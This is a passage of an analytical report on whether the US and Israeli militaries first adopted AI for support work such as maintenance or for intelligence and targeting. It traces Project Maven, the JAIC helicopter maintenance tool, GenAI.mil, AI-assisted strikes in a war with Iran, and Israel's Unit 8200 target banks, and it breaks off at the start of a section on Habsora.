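# How the United States, Israel, Ukraine and China Began Using Military AI

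## What does it mean to say that militaries adopt AI through support work first?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise need a person's perception or judgement. These tasks range from estimating when a truck's gearbox will fail to steering a drone onto a tank. Many officers and analysts make the support-first claim, which is that armed forces adopt AI first for logistics, maintenance, training, medical care and administration, and only later for combat. Whether the claim holds for the United States, Israel, Ukraine and China depends heavily on what counts as AI and what counts as support.

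### What armed forces mean by AI

The US Department of Defense defined AI in 2018 as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, and most armed forces use some version of that wording. The definition is loose, and when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 39 organizations across the department for *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it found no consistent definition among them. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) prefer the philosopher Luciano Floridi's tighter definition of AI as an engineered system that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals that people set, and that can learn from data and improve its own behaviour.

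The starting date of military AI shifts by decades depending on how AI is defined. In the 1980s American forces deployed the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which contained expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. Once operators switched on the automatic mode, Patriot and Aegis could engage incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) counts them as early military AI. If that is right, AI reached American combat units some forty years ago, which undermines the claim that militaries adopt AI through support work first. But people who make this claim nearly always mean machine learning, programs that find patterns in large sets of data, and from here on "AI" chiefly refers to machine learning.

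### The kinds of military work

Predictive maintenance is the standard example of AI in support work. Sensors measure how an engine is running, and a model compares the readings with past failures to estimate which part will fail next. Mechanics then replace that part before it fails. FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute, also lists automated warehouses, digital assistants and forecasts of how much clothing and equipment soldiers will need.

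Intelligence analysts use satellite images, drone video, radio intercepts and social-media posts to work out who and what is where. Armed forces now collect far more of this material than analysts can review. Vision models pick out vehicles and buildings in images, and language models search text for names, places and plans.

Command and control means directing forces by keeping track of the situation, planning and giving orders. The software for it includes situational-awareness systems, which show friendly and enemy positions on a shared live map, and decision-support systems, which also recommend actions but formally leave the decision to a person. Decision-support systems can help almost anyone on a staff. In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's examples, an air defender sees possible threats and the units able to intercept them, while a logistics planner sees which units will soon run short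 of ammunition.

Targeting means finding, identifying, approving and assigning things or people to be attacked. Staffs often keep approved targets in a target bank, a list they prepare before or during a war. Autonomous weapons also automate the attack itself. Wood and colleagues distinguish between weapons that need AI only for the last stretch of flight, for instance after jamming cuts the link to the operator, weapons that run a whole engagement alone, and swarms that act together.

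### Why anyone would expect support to come first

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) uses economics to explain why AI suits some military work better than other work. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier by filling in missing information from existing data, but it does not supply judgement, which means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. AI should therefore work best where data are plentiful and someone can set the goal in advance. Logistics and administration meet both conditions because peacetime bureaucracy has already given them structure, while strategy and command meet neither. Intelligence and planning have enough data but require difficult judgement, so people have to guide and audit the machine. Automation is dangerous where the goal is clear but the data are poor, and the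 paper's example is a targeting error.

In Breaking Defense's *Forget The Terminator* (2018), Brigadier General Matthew Easley, then head of the US Army's new AI task force, described supply tasks as "easier problems, a little more constrained" than front-line combat. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger turned think-tank analyst, pointed out that soldiers at a forward base can bulldoze the ground flat for a robot and mark the obstacles, and that when the robot breaks down, there are mechanics nearby and no enemy in sight. Combat offers none of this, and it adds an opponent who tries to deceive the machine. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) describes a test in which marines hid inside a cardboard box to approach an autonomous weapon system, and its sensors missed them.

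These are reasons to think that AI works better in support roles, but they don't establish that armed forces adopt it there first, since an army may choose a mediocre tool for an urgent job over a good tool for a routine one. The premise about data is also weaker than it seems, because a bureaucracy can produce many records that a model can't use. When Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined how the US Army resupplies its artillery with ammunition, they found that individual units kept much of the necessary data in slides and home-made spreadsheets. FFI rated the Norwegian defence logistics organization's readiness for AI as low, and its readiness for digital tools in general as no better.

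### Three versions of the claim

Some people who repeat the claim mean that support uses come earlier in time. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), a summary of a RAND Corporation study for Congress, divides military AI into enterprise uses such as hospital records, "mission support", and operational uses inside weapon systems. It estimates that investment as of 2019 would lead to large-scale use within five years for enterprise AI, in five to ten years for most mission support, and in more than ten years for most operational AI, with some exceptions.

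Testing this version requires knowing when a country's armed forces first regularly used AI for each kind of work. The kind with the earliest date is that country's entry route. The claim holds for that country if a maintenance tool was in routine service before AI was used in intelligence, command, targeting or weapons, but not if a targeting system came first. Contracts, trials and press releases are weak evidence either way, because many projects never get past the trial stage.

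Others mean that support makes up the largest share of early projects. Checking this would require a full list of projects, sorted by purpose, and a decision about what to count. An AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the current US administration calls the Department of Defense, shows how much the answer depends on that decision, although the memo is far too recent to be evidence about early projects. Of its seven priority projects, three are for warfighting, two for intelligence and two for "enterprise", roughly office and support work, so support makes up less than a third of the projects. But one of the enterprise projects is meant to give three million staff access to commercial AI models, and it would rank far ahead of all the others in a count of users. For China, the nearest substitute for a list of projects is the military's published contracts.

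Support work can account for most of a military's AI systems even if the military's first AI system was for combat. For example, an army might field a single targeting system and then buy forty maintenance tools.

The strongest version of the claim is that support uses lead to later combat use. Breaking Defense describes one way this can happen. Before a supply truck can drive itself, the Army has to fit it with electronic controls, which also allow remote engine monitoring and automatic collision avoidance. Soldiers get used to the controls, and developers learn from the soldiers' complaints. Bryan McVeigh, an Army project manager, expected the Army to learn from such machines what its planned Robotic Combat Vehicle would need.

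The order of events is weak evidence for the causal version, since advances in commercial AI could produce both the truck and the fighting vehicle. Confirming it would require evidence that something passed from a support project to a combat one, such as code, training data, experienced people or a commander's trust, and some reason to think the combat system would have arrived later without it. A combat system that did not draw on support work would count against the causal version, as would influence in the other direction, from combat to support. For example, a US Army corps had made a decision-support system central to its targeting by 2022, and in 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco proposed a similar system for resupplying ammunition, partly because faster targeting uses it up sooner. This is only a proposal about one army, but in it combat AI creates the demand for logistics AI, which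 is the reverse of what the causal version predicts.

### Where intelligence analysis belongs

All three versions need a line between support and combat, and intelligence analysis sits right on it.

Suppose a drone films a road for ten hours. Software labels each object in each frame, for example as a "truck", and records a confidence score, the time and the place. In one unit, the labels go into an archive. Weeks later, an analyst searches it for every truck that stopped at a certain compound and doesn't have to watch nine hours of empty road. In another unit, the labels appear on a screen within seconds. An officer checks one truck against other reports and nominates it as a target, and a commander assigns an aircraft to hit it. Both units use the same model, which makes the same mistakes, but a wrong label that wastes a few minutes of the analyst's time in the first unit can lead to a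 strike that kills the driver of a bread van in the second.

Anyone who classes that software as support will conclude that an army which started with it went support-first. Anyone who classes it as targeting will conclude the opposite, from the same facts. Published schemes do disagree about where the work belongs:

| Scheme | How it divides military AI | Where intelligence analysis falls |
|---|---|---|
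| Tarraf and colleagues | Enterprise, mission support, operational | Mission support; their example is Project Maven, which labels drone video |
| Goldfarb and Lindsay | By how plentiful the data are and how hard the judgement is | With planning, apart from logistics and from targeting errors |
| Plummer | Uses that are ready now, and a redesign of the forces that should wait | Ready now, alongside logistics, training and administration |
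| Department of War | Warfighting, intelligence, enterprise | A category of its own |

From here on, this report follows the last of these and treats intelligence analysis as its own category, separate from support and combat. It classifies software by how it is used, whatever the product is called. Software counts as intelligence analysis when its output helps people understand a situation, and as targeting when staff use the output to pick or assign something to attack. One product can therefore count under both, with a separate date for each. If a country began with intelligence analysis, that is not evidence that either support or combat came first.

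The rule is hard for outsiders to apply because they often cannot see who receives the output. Even the Department of War blurs its own distinction, listing under intelligence a project to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

### What a comparison of 25 countries found

*The Very Long Game* (Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky, 2024), a book of case studies on 25 countries, is the broadest check on the claim so far. It was produced for the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg and includes all four countries examined here. Each chapter covers the same six topics: how the armed forces think about AI, develop it, organize for it, pay for it, field it and train for it. The book draws on open sources and interviews with experts, and describes the situation in late 2023 and early 2024. In *Book Review*, written for the Australian Army's research centre, Hamilton and Hepworth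 call it the most comprehensive analysis of its type to date.

Countries developing military AI most often prioritize combining it with uncrewed systems such as drones, mostly for surveillance and reconnaissance, either to improve the shared picture of the battlefield or to help with targeting and strikes. Predictive maintenance and logistics are in the second group of priorities, together with cyber operations, which suggests that support work has not come first everywhere. Borchert and colleagues link this second group to the general preference for AI that relies on large amounts of data, which fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning.

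The list of AI uses that countries had actually fielded is similar at the top, with uncrewed systems and reconnaissance first, followed by target detection and data analytics. Support work was common but far from dominant. Almost half the countries used AI for predictive maintenance and logistics, and about as many used it for simulation-based training.

This is limited evidence against the version about share. The comparison counts countries that have a given use, so a country with one experimental drone counts as much as a country with fifty maintenance tools. Borchert and colleagues warn that treating a single project as a national focus can inflate its importance and hide how immature it is. Very few of the projects had become established procurement programmes. Spending is not a reliable common measure either, since annual figures ran from a few hundred thousand dollars to nearly five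 billion and governments define their budget lines differently. The comparison has little bearing on the version about dates, because a snapshot of 2024 does not show what came first. The book also does not trace whether anything passed from support work to combat.

### What secrecy does to the count

Borchert and colleagues relied on open sources, as does nearly everyone else who writes on the subject. A ministry has far more reason to hide software that finds missile launchers than software that forecasts demand for boots, so counts from public records will tend to make support work look more common than it is.

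Counting only public projects can overstate how much of a military's AI work is support. Suppose an armed force runs 100 AI projects, of which 40 are support, and that 90 per cent of the support projects are public but only 30 per cent of the others are. An outsider would see 36 support projects and 18 others, and would report that two thirds of the projects are support, when the true figure is 40 per cent. In general, the ratio of support to other projects that an outsider sees equals the true ratio multiplied by *p/q*, where *p* is the share of support projects that are public and *q* is the share of other projects that are public, neither of which outsiders know.

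Even the United States, which publishes more than most countries, has gaps in its public record. The Pentagon's first AI inventory, from April 2021, listed 685 projects and left out everything classified. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a companion audit on AI for weapon systems, reports that the department could not say which of the 685 were for warfighting and which for logistics. RAND reviewed the Pentagon's AI investments for the study behind its forecast, but the results are in an annex closed to the public, according to *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, 2020). The Department of War also put some of its 2026 initiatives in classified annexes. Civilian agencies must submit inventories of their AI uses, but GAO notes that the Department of Defense is exempt.

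Combat AI can also go unnoticed even when it is not classified. AI is usually a component of something else, and GAO explains that the Pentagon's reporting rules for information-technology budgets exempt spending on software embedded in weapon systems because it is hard to isolate. The image recognition inside a missile may have no name or invoice of its own, unlike a stand-alone maintenance program.

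Other biases make support work less visible. The 2021 inventory also omitted projects paid for from the operations and maintenance budget, which covers day-to-day running costs, so it probably missed some support work. Arms companies advertise their battlefield products, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, an American data-software company, without much scrutiny. Few reporters write about support work such as supplying spare parts. In peacetime, secrecy probably distorts the record more than publicity does, though no one has measured this, and publicity could easily have the larger effect in a war that the press follows closely.

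Because of secrecy, public evidence that targeting came first is stronger than public evidence that support work came first. An early targeting system can stay secret for years, so maintenance software may appear first in the public record simply because the targeting system has not been disclosed. Overturning a record in which targeting comes first would require an even earlier support project that had been kept secret, which is less likely.

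## Did the United States begin with support work?

Project Maven, which applied image recognition to drone video in 2017, complicates the claim that the US military began using AI for support work, because it came before the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The JAIC, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to spread AI across the armed services, fits the claim well, since its first projects dealt with helicopter engines and wildfires.

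### Project Maven, from April 2017

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. He placed it under the undersecretary of defense for intelligence and asked for a first report in five days. The team was to add software to existing programmes in 90-day sprints, starting with algorithms that detect and classify objects in drone video and alert an analyst to them.

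The Pentagon chose drone video deliberately. Experts from industry and universities had advised it to look for a narrow problem with plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm, according to Allen (2017) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. People give much the same reasons for starting in a maintenance depot, but the Pentagon applied them to surveillance footage. A team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of what one drone recorded, and much of their work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

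Maven used deep learning, in which a neural network adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match examples that people have labelled. By December 2017, people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, and the team wanted a million by the end of January. The team also had to build its own clusters of graphics processors, because the Department of Defense's existing computers were not designed for this kind of training. The department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* gives the immediate aim as recognizing 38 classes of objects, especially ones that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State group (ISIS). Colonel Drew Cukor, the marine who ran the project day to day, hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

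In early December 2017, just over six months after the project started, the first algorithms reached analysts supporting drone missions against ISIS. Allen put the cost at about $70 million and called the project the department's first attempt to deploy deep learning in a combat theatre.

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, says that analysts at an American base in Somalia soon stopped using the algorithms the team sent them. The software judged each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it labelled everything in sight. Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' job to work alongside them and coax them into trying again. They had to settle details such as whether to mark a person with an outline or with a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Opinions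 began to shift when an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, Manson calls the system "extremely shonky" for years afterwards. Allen reported strong praise from users, but that was within weeks of the first deployment, so Manson's later account probably deserves more weight.

Maven began with intelligence analysis, but it is harder to say when it moved into targeting. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Manson's book to describe the October 2019 American raid on the compound of ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The vehicle was carrying three farm workers home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

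That was targeting, but it was probably not the first case. In February 2019, Breaking Defense's *Fix It Before It Breaks* already described Maven as a way to locate terrorist suspects so that drones or commandos could strike them. The number of strikes Maven contributed to is still classified.

### The Black Hawk project, from 2018

In mid-2018 the Pentagon picked Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, to run the new JAIC. Its first two initiatives were predicting when H-60 helicopters, which include the Black Hawk, would need maintenance, and mapping spreading wildfires for disaster responders.

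The 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, an Army unit that flies special forces, already planned to analyse data from the H-60 fleet, so a helicopter maintenance tool had a ready user. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD's New AI Center Ramps Up* adds that a recent Pentagon order had set a minimum readiness level of 80 per cent, which made any tool that kept aircraft flying attractive. The work also looked manageable. Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's chief technology officer, later told Tadjdeh (2020), in *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Keeps Branching Out*, that predictive maintenance and disaster relief were "starter AI projects" whose algorithms "were not that hard".

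Shanahan told the journalist Adam Stone that the original problem was sand, which can melt inside an H-60 helicopter's engine when it flies in the desert, with possibly catastrophic results. Mechanics could take a broken engine apart afterwards to learn what had gone wrong, or service every engine at intervals based on how quickly the type usually wears out. The JAIC wanted to predict engine failures instead.

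The maintenance records had to be prepared first, and Shanahan thought that cleaning and labelling data was generally harder than developing the algorithm. It wasn't clear that the Army recorded maintenance in the same way as Special Operations Command, which oversees the regiment. The regiment prepared much of its own data. The JAIC also worked on an Army tool, the Composite Learning Algorithm for Records Evaluation (CLARE), which was meant to help people build AI models faster by showing how entries in maintenance records relate to one another. In May 2019 a Pentagon spokeswoman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that CLARE had run on more than 40 million records and was better than 90 per cent accurate. If that figure applied to individual records, CLARE could still have been wrong about as many as four million. At the time, the JAIC was extending the tool to Navy and Air Force records.

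With the data in better shape, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University could look for warning signs. The university's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021) describes a model that searched engine temperatures, pressures and speeds for combinations that tended to come before trouble, such as overheating during startup, so that it could flag an engine that might fail within a few flight hours. The regiment looked after its helicopters so well that the data contained very few failures, and a model that learns almost entirely from healthy engines can be right nearly every time by never raising an alarm. The researchers partly got around this problem by building the physics of the engine into the model, so that it had less to learn from examples.

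In March 2019, the JAIC delivered a model for maintaining Black Hawk helicopters, which Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New AI Center Has Delivered Maintenance Tool For Black Hawks* identifies as the center's first product. By then, work on the sand problem had expanded into 12 lines of effort.

The project also dealt with engines that had already failed. *AMCOM G-3 partners with JAIC* (Parrish, 2021) gives an example in which a mechanic in the field reports that an engine is producing too little torque and sends it to the Army's depot at Corpus Christi, Texas. Workers there take it apart, inspect each component and write a report, which experts use to decide on the cause, such as a foreign object in the engine. The JAIC paid for AutoFire, a tool that infers the main cause from the teardown data and reduces the need for a board of people to do it. In principle, a confirmed cause is also a better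 training example for the prediction model than a report of low torque.

In May 2020, more than a year after the first delivery, the JAIC still had not solved the basic problems and asked companies and universities for help. Nextgov's *Pentagon Wants Better Data For Its Predictive Aircraft Maintenance AI* (2020) lists inaccurate and incomplete historical records, the difficulty of turning old data into real-time predictions, and the need to give mechanics results they could trust. By November, according to the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, the regiment's maintainers were using the engine model. The JAIC's project with Carnegie Mellon had ended in September, and the university carried on with the Army's AI task force.

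There seems to be no public measurement of the Black Hawk tool's effect on readiness. Deasy spoke of early returns on investment but gave no number. The closest figures come from a different programme, which used software from the company C3.ai. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, handed that programme to the Air Force and Army in 2019. DIU reports a 40 per cent reduction in unscheduled maintenance on high-priority Air Force aircraft subsystems and 24 per cent fewer severe in-flight malfunctions in the Army. The results are encouraging, but DIU was reporting on its own programme, and neither figure is a readiness rate, the share of aircraft fit to fly a mission.

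Shanahan called the JAIC's disaster-relief work "a logical extension of Project Maven" because it used the same kind of computer vision, first to plot the edge of a fire and later to find floods, damaged buildings and blocked roads. Requests for this work came from units that had dealt with fires in California and hurricanes on the East Coast the year before.

### The turn to warfighting in 2020

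By late 2020 the JAIC had about 30 projects in six areas, and joint warfighting had become the flagship. In May 2020 it awarded the main contract for that work, worth up to $806 million, to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Mulchandani did not expect to spend that much, since the JAIC's entire budget over a couple of years was about $800 million. Still, the contract allowed for a lot of combat work at a center that had received $89 million in fiscal year 2019 and $268 million in 2020.

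Mulchandani called joint warfighting the hardest problem in the department. The JAIC would begin with decision support and ways for people and machines to work together, then move towards autonomy. Meanwhile, the center continued its support work. It supplied software that checked thousands of administrative and financial documents, and when the COVID-19 pandemic arrived, it built a dashboard that helped the National Guard deal with panic buying.

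Mulchandani's account, in which easy maintenance algorithms led to harder military ones, resembles the support-first claim. It is a fair history of the JAIC, but it leaves out the project that the JAIC's first director had come from.

### Office chatbots and a department-wide platform

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, further encouraged the use of AI for office work. In 2023 the Navy introduced Amelia, a program that answered routine technical-support questions, and in June 2024 the Air Force launched NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for writing, coding and everyday questions on a secure network. Major Michael Kanaan, a deputy chief information officer at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), argued that AI's most profound short-term effects would be in the back office, and complained that people overlooked it because it lacked glamour. Air & Space Forces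 Magazine reported his examples, which ranged from budgets and flight schedules to better sermons from chaplains. In 2024 he was still making the case for starting with support work, saying that such tasks "offer a lower barrier to entry and present less risk".

The Pentagon opened a department-wide platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, at first with Google's Gemini models. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Constantin counts these as daily users, but Hale (2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) gives the same number as workers who use the platform, which is a much weaker claim. As Hale's title suggests, one of their uses for it was drafting reports to Congress. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini at the end of August (Vincent, 2026,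 *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, a senior official said that more than two million people had used the platform in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These figures count users and don't measure how much work the platform saved.

### Maven becomes a targeting system

Maven meanwhile moved from labelling video to running strikes. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over building a single display for everything Maven collected, which became the Maven Smart System. Cukor had long been frustrated by the separation between the people who gather intelligence and the people who act on it. By Manson's account, Cukor put much of his effort into getting around the intelligence side and delivering AI straight to operations.

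CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on public demonstrations to explain how users carry out a strike with the software. A vision model finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video and puts a yellow box around it. A user checks the label and selects the target. The software then ranks nearby aircraft and other weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the job used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved each detection between them by hand. In 2024 the command responsible for the Middle East fed the software data from 179 sources.

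The best-known measure of the gain comes from exercises. Between 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had used more than 2,000. But exercises are less demanding than war, and CSIS is not a detached observer of Maven, since a co-author of its account also wrote the admiring 2017 article in the *Bulletin*. The Pentagon nonetheless kept buying the system. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a five-year contract in May 2024 would extend it to thousands of users at five of the Pentagon's major commands. By May 2025, Maven had more than 20,000 users.

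### The "AI-first" policy and the war with Iran

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The memo with the seven priority projects is mostly a schedule for adoption. Every service, command and agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects of its own. The newest commercial models were to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and the CDAO was to measure how much people used each system so that funding could be based on use. Exercises that made no serious use of AI would have their funding reviewed. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any internal requirement not set by law. Hegseth judged that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment".

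In this plan, the Department of War gave support work and combat equal priority and sought to speed up both at once. First demonstrations of all seven projects were due within six months. The memo also called for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of AI, a term that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to accept.

The war with Iran then tested Maven on a larger scale than before. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, named Operation Epic Fury by the Pentagon, and 13,000 in the first 38 days. They used the Maven Smart System throughout, with Claude as its language model. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, repeats an estimate from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's vision models. The official estimated that staff could process fewer than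 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 once Claude was added.

The last figure, 5,000 targets a day, can only describe how many the staff were able to process, because American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Manson noted that 1,000 targets in a day need not be the result of AI, although the command running the war said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Steckler concludes that faster strikes brought no strategic success. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in March on the doubts that followed a strike on a school in Minab. The Pentagon now dates the end of Epic Fury to 5 May, according to *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict* (LaPorta), though operations against Iran continued after that.

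The war strengthened Maven's position. In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make it a program of record (a formal programme with its own place in the budget) by the end of the fiscal year. Maven's users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to an official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps expanded its Maven licence on 1 October (*Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, Vincent, 2026).

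By then the software was also moving into support work. In September, Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that it now helped with logistics, readiness and budgeting, and Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. Maintenance AI has spread with less publicity. In July 2026, seven years after the first Black Hawk model, an Air Force official told McDonald (*USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts*) that such tools were typically used on commercial-type engines, for which airlines and other civilian operators already had them.

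### Did support come first in time?

The best evidence that the United States began with support work comes from Carnegie Mellon. By 2021, its laboratory had been working on predictive maintenance for military aircraft for about ten years, first on the Air Force's F-16s and then on the Navy's Osprey, so the work began around 2011, well before Maven. If Air Force mechanics were routinely using those models before December 2017, the support-first claim is right about the United States, at least as a claim about dates. The university says such analysis helps maintenance crews avoid groundings, but it describes the benefit for the F-16 as an estimated *potential* saving of more than $100 million a year, which is not how people usually describe a tool in daily use. A record of an F-16 unit using the model before then would change the answer.

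Maven arrived in December 2017, but the analysts in Somalia switched it off, so regular use started later than the announcements suggest, at least in Somalia. Someone defending the claim could argue that Maven's arrival therefore doesn't count. But the same standard weakens the case for the Black Hawk tool, which the JAIC delivered in March 2019. Fourteen months later, the JAIC was still asking for help with the tool's data and with gaining mechanics' trust.

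On the public record, the United States probably began with intelligence analysis, since AI for that purpose was delivered more than a year before the JAIC's maintenance tool. This doesn't show that combat uses came before support. The dates for targeting and support are close. In February 2019, a journalist described Maven as a means of finding people to strike, a month before the first Black Hawk model was delivered. The only documented strike is from that October. A one-month gap between a journalist's summary and a delivery date is too weak a basis for deciding which came first. But because the strikes are classified, any correction to the record is more likely to move the date for targeting earlier.

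The United States did begin with support work under RAND's classification, which lists Maven as "mission support". Within two years, however, Maven's software was helping to find people to kill.

### Did support make up the largest share?

The JAIC's list of six areas is about the best public guide to its priorities in the early years. Three of the areas are support work (logistics, health and business processes), and the other three are joint warfighting, information warfare and threat reduction. The JAIC had therefore moved beyond the support work it started with. The list also leaves out Maven, which cost about $70 million, not far below the JAIC's whole budget for 2019. GAO found that officials could not sort the department's 685 projects into warfighting and logistics, so it remains unclear whether the department as a whole began with support work.

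The claim looks much stronger in 2026 if measured by number of users. GenAI.mil has two million weekly users and Maven has some 100,000, a ratio of about twenty to one. Some GenAI.mil users are intelligence analysts and war planners, so the true share of support work is lower, though it would take a lot of them to change the overall result. The comparison may look different if measured by spending, since the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing battles. GenAI.mil also opened only in December 2025, so its user numbers don't show what American forces did first.

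### Did support lead to combat?

The argument for a causal link rests on one office, the CDAO. It absorbed the JAIC in 2022 and took over part of Maven the same year. In March 2026 Feinberg gave it the whole of the Maven Smart System. An office with roots in helicopter maintenance therefore came to run the country's main targeting software. It may well have brought skills in buying AI and managing data. But nothing in the public history of either project suggests that the maintenance work supplied anything the targeting software needed. Maven had its own data, computers and contractors before the JAIC existed.

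Influence in the opposite direction is much easier to find. Shanahan moved from Maven to the JAIC, and the wildfire maps used Maven's computer vision. Special Operations Command gave its data to Maven before giving it to the helicopter project. Even AutoFire, the tool for finding out why engines fail, came from an "Algorithmic Warfare" program office, whose name suggests a connection with Maven's team.

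The war with Iran gave the Pentagon another reason to extend its use of AI from combat to support work. Harper reports that Stanley, after describing the 13,000 targets, asked whether American supply chains could keep up that pace for months or years. He said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its logistics data all the way back to the factories. He said his office was working on that problem next.

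## How did Israel come to use AI for intelligence and targeting first?

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) turned to AI to solve a more specific problem than the Pentagon's, a shortage of targets. In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli air force hit every target it knew of within a few weeks, while Hamas, the armed group that ran the territory, kept fighting. The IDF searched its intelligence for new targets with AI, and by May 2021 it was using the results in combat. It also began setting up automated warehouses that year.

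### A shortage of targets

Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, had long kept a target bank with precise coordinates for Hamas and Hezbollah sites and people, sometimes down to the floor of an apartment building. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve each entry before it was added. The fullest account of this work is a Washington Post investigation from late 2024, which the NZ Herald republished. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them anonymously.

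Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser who worked on targeting, told AFCEA, an American association for military communications, that 20 to 30 intelligence officers usually needed around 300 days to find 200 targets. He said the target list ran out in the first three or four weeks of a war. The IDF was short of analysts' time, so more aircraft would only have used up the list sooner.

In 2019 the new chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, ordered the creation of a Targeting Directorate to bring together all the units that looked for targets and speed up their work. Israel National News reported at the time that the new directorate would use machine learning from the Military Intelligence Directorate. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, explains in *Israel's Targeting AI* that the aim was to fill the target bank before a war began. Kochavi later said the directorate had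 hundreds of officers and soldiers (The Jewish Press, 2024).

### The data the IDF already had

Kochavi said the IDF "almost didn't have to build new sensors" for the directorate's Targets Center, which opened in March 2019. According to JNS, he attributed the center's results to connecting existing sensors and sources to AI.

The IDF had been combining its data since its 2006 war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. A former head of IDF communications told C4ISRNET that intelligence units and the air force used data well in that war but could not get it to the ground forces. Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, later built a single database, which soldiers call "the pool", for all military intelligence.

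By early 2014 Unit 8200 was experimenting with data science. It had collected far more messages and call records than its analysts could read, and commercial tools could now translate and analyse Arabic and Farsi. Its leaders considered hiring Palantir, which later built the Pentagon's Maven display, but decided to write their own software. The software had mixed results. For example, Hamas members often said "watermelon" when they meant a bomb, and the software couldn't tell those conversations from ones about fruit.

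All of this software helped people analyze the intelligence they had collected. Israel began using AI for targeting with the arrival of the new directorate and a commander who wanted to rebuild Unit 8200 around AI.

### The reorganization of Unit 8200

During a sabbatical year at the US National Defense University in 2019, Yossi Sariel wrote *The Human-Machine Team*, which he published under a pen name. He argued that armies could use people's digital trails to build target banks of thousands of suspects, and that in wartime AI would "blast open" the "human bottleneck" that slowed targeting. He also predicted that AI could replace 80 per cent of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years.

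In the summer of 2020, Kochavi chose Sariel to lead Unit 8200, and Sariel took command in February 2021. He reorganized its work into what commanders called "AI factories", housed in a targets centre at the Nevatim air base in southern Israel. Each division wrote hundreds of algorithms for specific tasks. The unit cut its Arabic specialists, removed several leaders who seemed to resist AI and disbanded some groups that didn't work on data mining. By October 2023, 60 per cent of its staff had engineering and technology jobs, twice as many as a decade earlier.

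### From raw data to an approved target

The best-known product of this work is Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel". Unit 8200 developed it, and it won a military innovation award in 2020, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023).

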